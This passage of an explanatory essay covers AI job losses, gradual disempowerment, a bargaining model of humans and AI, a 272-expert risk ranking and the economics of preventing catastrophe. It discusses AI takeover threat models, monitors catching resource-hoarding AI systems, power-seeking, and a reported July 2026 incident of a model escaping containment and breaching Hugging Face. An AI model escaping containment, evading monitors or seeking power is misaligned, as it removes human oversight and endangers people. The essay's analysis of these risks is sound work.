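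Announced layoffs are a worse guide. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (IBTimes UK, *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs*, 2026), compared with 54,836 in all of 2025 (IBTimes Australia, *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*, 2026). But the monthly count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do office work did not decline in October, so these counts probably reflect how companies explain their layoffs as much as what caused them. They also leave out people who were never hired, the group in which the payroll study found the effect.

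Unemployment was 4% in November. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a Yale analysis in October found no clear link between AI use and employment. By contrast, EuroZprávy.cz's *Nahradí AI lidské zaměstnance?* reports that the number of 26- to 30-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell 3.4% in the year to November, which could mean displacement is moving up the age range.

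AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some white-collar occupations, though nobody can say exactly how much. There is no sign yet that employers need fewer workers overall. The available data lag the technology, since AI agents improved a lot during 2026 and companies take time to reorganise around them.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seizes power. People influence governments and economies deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can function without them. Even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and so has some reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without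 it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it protects people more than elections do.

In the United States, around 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that money would go elsewhere. Companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them. The companies earning those profits could spend some of the money lobbying for laws that let them replace more people. A company that refused to replace its workers would lose business to companies that replaced theirs.

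Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, which might not look like a disaster, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general account of how present harms could turn into an existential catastrophe. She contrasts decisive risk, where one abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI does the damage, with accumulative risk, where accumulated harms weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The harms she lists include worker displacement, surveillance, disinformation and discrimination.

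These accounts depend on different amounts of job loss. In Kasirzadeh's, a long period of high unemployment could seriously damage trust and political stability, even if most people still had jobs. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing most human labour but not on an economic collapse, so a booming economy would be no evidence against it. Steady wages wouldn't be much evidence either, because in one simplified scenario in their paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then fall sharply before automation is complete.

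Today's shortage of entry-level jobs could be an early step on this path. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they invest less in learning it, which makes AI more necessary. Companies that hire few junior staff now will have few experienced ones in 15 years, though that is still far from an economy that doesn't need people.

### A model of who needs whom

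Some economists and company leaders expect people and AI to go on needing each other, however capable AI becomes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) tests this expectation with a game-theoretic model. The term "mutualism" comes from biology, where it means a relationship that leaves both partners better off than they would be apart. In the model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The AI acts as if it has a goal of its own, which may or may not include human welfare.

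Let *θ* be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people, and let *x* be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI's goal gives no weight to human welfare, mutualism is possible only when

*x* < 1 − *θ*.

Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive, so that people could live as well as before on a fifth of them. If the AI would lose half its output without people, it gains from any deal that gives them less than half the resources, so they can get their fifth. If it would lose only a tenth, it will give up at most a tenth, and people can no longer get the fifth they need by being useful.

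This condition depends on how well the AI could manage without people, not on how capable it is. A very capable AI that still needed people to build its chips would have good reason to pay them.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If AI can take over land and energy in the meantime, that minimum could be less than people had before. If the AI can buy the same labour from several groups of workers, they undercut each other until none gets more than the minimum. Only people who control something with no substitute, such as the supply of advanced chips, keep their leverage, and they may not share the proceeds.

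People would have another kind of leverage if they could harm the AI, for instance by damaging its data centres. In the example, an AI that would lose only a tenth of its output without people might still give them a fifth of the resources if it would lose another 15% in a conflict. Capability does matter here, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable system's output. Once both kinds of leverage are gone, people stay as well off as before only if the AI's goal gives enough weight to their welfare. If the AI can always find a use for more resources, the weight required approaches 100% as it becomes more capable.

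Competition among AI systems makes this harder to maintain, since a system that leaves people nothing has more resources to spread with. Suppose some systems leave people 20% of their resources and the rest leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the systems that leave nothing and take 30% of their resources, the expected penalty is only 15%, so those systems still keep more on average and spread faster.

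Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, can do people more harm and has less to fear from them. Much of the dispute is about whether AI would become more independent. The fall in junior hiring shows that AI can do some of the work of junior staff, but this is very weak evidence that it could run power stations and chip factories by itself. Readers who doubt that AI will ever have goals of its own can still use the model by substituting the AI's owners for the AI. The question is then how much those owners care about everyone else.

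### Votes, new jobs and redistribution

People don't need a job to vote or own property. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments compete for their votes and protect their pensions, so a person's influence doesn't always depend on their labour. But retired people live in countries that still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. Votes and property rights also need someone to enforce them. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, the enforcer would be another AI or a constraint built into the AI, and people would have to rely on its goals.

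Earlier automation is the best evidence on the optimists' side. Machines took over weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Something similar is happening now on a small scale. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have created 319,000 more American construction jobs since 2022 than wider industry trends would have produced. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks, whereas AI may eventually do the new tasks too. Mohseni concedes that if new tasks for people keep appearing, AI could depend on people indefinitely, but also notes that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could replace them. The comparison is unfair to people, who can vote and own machines, but it does show that a long history of being useful doesn't guarantee being useful in the future.

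Governments could also tax the gains from AI and redistribute them. This would work as long as governments wanted to do it, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that it could keep people prosperous. But a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. That is a reason to set up redistribution early, while workers can still make it hard to abolish.

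Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe societies that slide towards catastrophe without resisting. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real people organise and change course when they feel threatened. The polls of September 2026, in which large majorities distrusted AI companies and wanted stricter rules, suggest that he has a point. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect the companies' growing wealth and influence to weaken it. But Jedlička also thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

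The argument for gradual disempowerment is plausible if AI comes to do nearly everything. It is much weaker as a claim about where today's job losses lead, so the main reason to help displaced workers is that they need help now.

### Policies for displaced workers and for everyone later

Income support clearly helps with the present harm, but it has to reach the people affected. American unemployment benefits generally go to people who have lost a job, and most of the affected young people in the payroll study never got the job. Income support does less against long-term disempowerment. It would prevent destitution, but recipients would depend on whoever provides the payments.

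Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, would rather aim for full employment. He wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. These jobs would help people now, including graduates who need experience. They would preserve people's influence only while people do them better than AI, which may last longer in care than in most work.

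Wider ownership of AI companies may better serve both concerns, because shareholders can receive dividends and vote whether or not they have jobs. It would do little for anyone at first. If a public fund owned a tenth of companies that paid out $500 billion a year, each American adult would get less than $200. The payments would grow large only if AI captured much of the economy, which is when people would need them. The votes matter too, because a fund that passes on dividends but leaves control to the founders provides only income support.

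Tools that complement workers would keep human labor necessary, which would protect the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues, and Mohseni, worry people will lose. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe software that helps a worker divide a budget and a set of tasks among several AI agents. They argue that the market may not produce the best tools by itself, because early designs often become the industry standard even when they are poor, so there is a case for public research. But such tools could make things worse for the people AI is hurting now. In the payroll data, complementary use was associated with more jobs only for older workers, and a manager with a good team of agents may see even less reason to hire a graduate. Subsidies for training posts would therefore have to accompany the tools.

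Some measures address only present job losses or only the long-term risk. Retraining a graphic designer who has lost her clients is worthwhile, but it would have almost no effect on who controls the economy in 2050. Other measures would not help her but might matter a great deal by then, such as preserving people's ability to penalize AI systems and choosing monitors from outside the systems they watch.

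Better statistics would be a cheap way to help with both the present harm and the long-term risk. No American dataset records everyone's employment, age and occupation each month, so economists still disagree about whether the gap for young workers is 2 points or 13. The same data would show whether the decline was spreading to experienced workers, as it should if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

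## How 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

No dataset measures job loss, biased hiring and the risk of an AI system escaping human control on one scale. Employment statistics can show roughly how many jobs AI has eliminated, but not whether job loss deserves more attention than the other two. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge these risks. The experts rated present harms and long-term risks much closer together than public debate suggests, though this is partly because of how the researchers defined a catastrophe.

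### Three rounds of anonymous judgment

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers share the spread of answers and the written reasons for them, and the experts can revise their own answers but don't have to agree. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest, and the written reasons help participants notice when they have understood a question differently from others.

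The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The 24 risks came from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 risks into categories. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. The levels ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the severity score is the average level. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points to the five levels, which makes the score

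(20 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 15 × 4 + 5 × 5) / 100 = 2.55.

The experts ranked the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported the last figure for false information.

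| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

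"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, that could cause harm through a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. The scores of these five risks are too close for their order to mean much.

Even if people make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks, the experts gave five of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, were between 5% and 10%. Misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values, fell from about 17% without mitigations to 9% with them. The experts therefore thought inequality and unemployment about as likely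 to cause a catastrophe as misaligned AI, given reasonable efforts against both.

The experts expected mitigations to reduce some risks more than others. They estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but would cut the chance from environmental harm, which PPC Land reported as 17%, by only about 30%. Saeri and colleagues caution that large risks have more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference because the two risks started out almost equal. The experts may have had different policies in mind, because the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence. The researchers also didn't ask what the mitigations would cost, so the study can't show which spending would do the most good.

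### Other questions, other orders

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Disinformation and influence, which refers to deliberate campaigns, came third with 22.1%. Unintended false information, which ranked fifth by severity, was not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

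The severity score can also give a different order from the chance of catastrophe. False information is in the top five by severity, yet the experts thought misalignment more likely to be catastrophic. Two invented risks show how this can happen:

| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0% | 60% | 35% | 5% | 3.45 |
| Risk B | 35% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 3.30 |

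Risk A is certain to do at least substantial harm, while Risk B may do little harm but is four times as likely to be catastrophic. A scores higher because the step from severe to catastrophic adds no more to the score than the step from negligible to minor. But the study defines substantial harm as up to 99 deaths, severe harm as up to a million, and catastrophic harm as more than a million. If we count these as 10, 10,000 and 1 million deaths, A causes about 54,000 expected deaths and B about 203,000.

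Someone who wants to prevent the largest expected loss of life should therefore use the chance of catastrophe rather than the severity score. The severity score is more useful to someone who cares mainly about how bad the typical case would be. It tends to give higher ranks to harms that are already happening.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

In this study, a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or the collapse of democracy worldwide. A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. According to MIT FutureTech, experts who thought a risk could cause several kinds of harm had to rate it by the most severe one. An expert could therefore give a risk a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

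This matters most for present harms, whose costs can add up to very large sums. PPC Land quotes an expert who said that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, which counts as substantial. By the same reasoning, 400,000 people at that salary would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for five years. Another expert thought it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. That also comes to $100 billion over five years. A third gave a 70% probability to substantial harm from discrimination, 30% to severe harm and 0% to catastrophe. The experts may have disagreed about discrimination itself, or only about whether to add up its costs.

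The scale also has no level above catastrophic, so a $100 billion loss and human extinction count the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than any financial loss can't use the study to compare misalignment with unemployment, because it doesn't show how much of the 9% or the 11% involves extinction.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that fixing the scale would take a separate Delphi study. They used the best scale they could find because they needed one that covered many kinds of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cost more than that every year.

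News coverage made the problem worse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with experts' estimate of about a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition only further down. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the team was not saying these things would definitely happen, only that experts thought they deserved attention now.

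The probabilities also shouldn't be added together or treated as independent, because the categories overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, that could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between companies could have made it more likely. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If these 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, it would be only about 21.5%, the figure for the most likely of them.

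### Specialists and forecasters

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when choosing their top concerns. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 66 for inequality and unemployment and 125 for misalignment. The ranking therefore compares the opinions of different groups. If labour specialists are more easily alarmed than alignment specialists, unemployment will rank too high, and the study can't detect this. People probably also choose a field partly because they think its problems are serious, which would raise the estimates for every risk.

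Saeri and colleagues reply that generalists lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. But they accept that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. Having everyone also rate a few of the same risks would partly correct for this, because the researchers could see which groups give higher ratings in general and adjust for it.

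Forecasting tournaments, another check, gave much lower figures for a catastrophe caused by AI, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues reply that their definition was much more lenient, since one of the tournaments required 800 million deaths. This is a good reply, because if about one in 60 of the catastrophes the Delphi experts had in mind killed that many people, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and a 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths could both be right.

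But the reply only shows that the tournament forecasts don't contradict the experts' estimates. Saeri and colleagues also say that the estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but they could still be almost ten times too high. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. A fairer test would be to ask such forecasters the Delphi questions with the same thresholds.

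Both groups' estimates might also include harm that would happen without AI. Commenting on Slattery's post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not just AI. Criminals already cause huge losses through cyberattacks, for example. If they use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, the losses will count as harm from AI even though AI has not increased them. A government deciding how much to spend on AI risks needs to know how much harm AI adds.

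### Stopping the clock in 2030

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon because they thought a shorter one would tie experts too closely to current AI and a longer one would make their answers more speculative. It also let experts judge every risk over the same period. If experts think misaligned AI has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, it isn't a long-term risk in the ordinary sense.

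However, the limit leaves out any harm that comes later. If an expert thinks misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2045, only the 5% counts. The limit also disadvantages harms that build up slowly, such as a gradual loss of human influence after AI replaces most workers. The 11% for inequality and unemployment therefore mostly reflects damage in this decade, and is weak evidence of whether job loss is an early stage of something worse.

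The answers are also a year old. One expert expected that by 2030 AI could reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. AI agents now often complete tasks that take a day or more. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts answering today might well give misalignment a higher number.

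### Why experts disagree

The Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and reading each other's reasons did not settle this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of podcast interviews, suggests a reason. The study used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technologists. The models classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The study then compared optimists with pessimists.

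On extinction and jobs, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop defences along the way, such as personal assistants that block manipulation by other AI systems. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would require extremely complex, bug-free software, and that there would be no second chance. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether someone can have a genuine connection with a machine.

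Optimists and pessimists also reached incompatible conclusions in 82% of the pairs on extinction but only 37% of the pairs on employment. For example, an optimist who expects AI to create new jobs and a pessimist who expects many office workers to lose theirs can both be right.

If disagreements are about forecasts and causes, better evidence could in principle resolve them. But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on one topic at a time, so they could have missed disagreements about which topics matter more. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to help displaced workers or reduce a small chance of extinction, because they have different views about what we owe future generations. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them and may have missed some.

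The Delphi experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all 24 risks, they rated the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as regulators, as highly or primarily responsible, and users and the public as most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into a model can reduce several risks at once, because one model can contribute to many kinds of harm. This supports giving a single regulator authority over both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that guardrails on models may do little about problems such as the replacement of human labour, which may also call for labour protections and competition policy.

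### Sorting risks by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and international contributors, uses a risk's urgency and potential consequences to decide what kind of response it needs. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how little time there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. A single ranking, by contrast, suggests that the top risk should get the most of everything.

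| | Limited consequences | Widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release and keep the means to intervene |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review from time to time | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

In the Delphi study, the risk of inequality and unemployment was two points apart from the risk of misalignment with mitigations, but under this rule the two need very different responses. Unemployment could affect whole societies, but it usually builds over years, so it belongs with the risks to monitor. The World Internet Conference recommends tracking the effects by occupation and population group, and using the results to adjust training and support for people changing jobs. It cites a Bank of Korea study that found 285,000 fewer 15- to 29-year-olds in work in June 2026 than four years earlier,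 with 268,000 of the lost jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The study couldn't isolate how much of the decline was caused by AI, which is a good reason to keep collecting data.

Misalignment has caused far less harm so far, but a capable system that escaped control might leave little time to respond, and the damage could be permanent. This risk therefore calls for testing before release. Developers would check for dangerous capabilities, restrict or delay a release if necessary, and make sure people could still take over or shut down the system.

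The rule is less clear than it looks in the table, because it gives no way to weigh the three parts of urgency. Unemployment is more urgent if current harm counts most than if the time left to intervene counts most. A graduate who can't find a first job needs help now, even if the labour market is changing slowly. The World Internet Conference accepts that situations within the same risk area can need different responses, so a government could give that graduate a training place while it monitors the wider trend.

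The rule removes some of the competition between near-term and long-term concerns, since labour economists and people who test models for deception rarely do each other's jobs. Both still need public money, and the rule doesn't determine how much each should get.

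## How much to spend on preventing catastrophe

Governments have a standard way to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and economists have applied it to AI. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is roughly the figure American agencies use when they write safety rules. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by studying their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work.

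In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the method to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than the United States' annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. People could spread the cost over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, which would come to 5–10% of their income each year if the spending eliminated the risk. By comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP while limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

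This argument counts only people who are already alive, so Müller and Spielkamp's objection to counting all future generations doesn't apply to it.

### Jones's model

How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, a typical person has an income *y* over a period of about ten years, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. At the end of the period, humanity either goes extinct or survives. The person chooses *x* to maximise

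*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the risk of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and *β* reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. Spending lowers the risk according to

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*),

where *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of it that money could ever remove, and *α* is how quickly money removes that share. Since *α* is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it.

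His baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The 1% is cautious, since the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

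| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
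| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending falls when money becomes much less effective, and also when it becomes much more effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. According to Gilson's (2026) interview with him, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, or about 170 times the estimated $1.8 billion that funders will give to AI safety in 2026.

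Most people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk couldn't afford $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. The model accounts for this by making each further dollar of lost consumption hurt more than the last. Without that feature, the baseline answer would be about 21%.

### How much risk does the money remove?

The best level of spending was zero in 33.1% of Jones's runs, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Solving his equation with the other baseline assumptions unchanged gives zero whenever the initial risk is below about 0.24%, or whenever spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk.

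No one knows whether the true effectiveness is above or below that 15%. No country has spent even 1% of its GDP on AI safety, and researchers can't observe how much a past grant lowered the chance of an event that hasn't happened. Jones treated every value from 0% to 99% as equally likely. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but giving more weight to low values would bring his average of 8.1% down. The model gives good reason to think the right amount could be enormous, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular amount.

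Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for benefits that arrive ten years later, those lives are worth $646 billion, which is more than the measures would cost.

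The measures would fail a cost-benefit test if they reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. To defend their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what the figure means but adds no evidence for it. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Their argument therefore supports far less spending on AI than Jones's does.

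### Two ways to spend $1 billion

Suppose a government can afford only one of two $1 billion programmes. One lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation. The other saves 20,000 lives for certain. By expected value, the extinction programme is four times as good.

If the designers of the risk-reduction programme overestimated its effect tenfold, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, and the certain programme would save two and a half times as many. The two programmes would save the same expected number of lives if the first reduced the risk by 0.00025 percentage points, but no existing method could distinguish that reduction from the 0.001 points its designers estimated.

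The figure of 0.001 comes from the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and guessed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. They consider this conservative but acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for it. The error could also go the other way, in which case the extinction programme would save 800,000 expected lives.

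The order also depends on what else the money could buy. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 250,000 people, three times as many as the extinction programme would save even if its designers are right. A contributor to an online discussion, *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, calculated that, counting only people alive today, reducing existential risk is more cost-effective than the best charities if each percentage point of reduction costs less than $234 billion. At the rate assumed here, it costs $1 trillion.

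An American agency applies a much easier test. About 3,300 of the 80,000 expected lives are American, so the programme costs roughly $300,000 for each of them, far below $10 million. It would still pass if its designers were ten times too optimistic, but not a hundred times. Preventing extinction can therefore be well worth the money by the standards a rich country applies to road safety, but still do less good per dollar than bednets for a donor who will help anyone in the world.

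### Counting people who don't exist yet

Longtermists think that making the distant future go well should be a particular concern today. Greaves and MacAskill defend the stronger view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions. Their most restricted estimate supposes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years with 10 billion lives per century, or 100 trillion lives. Reducing the chance of losing them by 1 in 100,000 is worth a billion lives. The programme to prevent extinction is now 50,000 times as good as the one with a certain benefit, so a tenfold error would not change which is better. Their main estimate allows for space settlement and conscious computers, and is 10 billion times larger.

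Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots". If losing future generations would be so overwhelmingly bad, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. Many people also reject the premise, because they think someone who never exists has lost nothing.

Discounting would give future lives some weight, but less than present ones. American agencies treat benefits as worth less the later they arrive, at rates from 2% to 7% a year. At 3%, one life today counts as much as about 2.6 million lives in 500 years, and the 100 trillion future lives count as about 3.4 billion. Including them would raise the extinction programme's total only from 80,000 to 114,000. But agencies discount because money can earn a return elsewhere and people prefer benefits sooner, and neither reason makes a death in 500 years less bad for the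 person who dies.

A better reason to give the future less weight is that it may not happen. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, as some longtermists estimate for this one, then surviving the present century leads to only four more on average. That is 40 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. The extinction programme would then save about 480,000 expected lives, including people now alive, and a 24-fold error would put the certain programme ahead again. Believing that the world is more dangerous therefore lowers the expected benefit of preventing a single catastrophe.

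Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If there is a 1% chance that humanity gets through the next few centuries and then becomes almost perfectly safe, the future still contains a trillion expected lives, and the programme saves 10 million of them. But the result then depends on a guess about the whole future of civilisation, which is even harder to check than a guess about AI research.

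Other critics doubt that anyone should act on very small probabilities of very large benefits. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has 1,000 times the expected value, but taking it almost certainly means that the 1,000 people die and no one is saved. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. Their main answer is that theories that reject such gambles have strange consequences too. At some point, such a theory must refuse a tiny reduction in the chance of winning, no matter how much larger the prize becomes in return.

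Greaves and MacAskill also argue that a chance of 1 in 100,000 isn't very small. People wear seatbelts even though driving 500 miles carries only a one-in-a-million risk of death. Their argument seems right for a government with $1 billion to spend. A donor who gives $10,000 changes the chance of extinction by only one in ten billion, and they accept that the case is less clear for such a donor.

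### Would advanced AI seek power?

Every calculation so far has assumed some probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. One of the main arguments for this assumption is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so an AI system with almost any goal might seek them, and a capable enough system might take control from people.

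In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June 2026, Thorstad argues that the argument for catastrophe moves too quickly from the claim that power would help an agent achieve most goals to the claim that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that seeks some power may want far less than it would need to disempower humanity.

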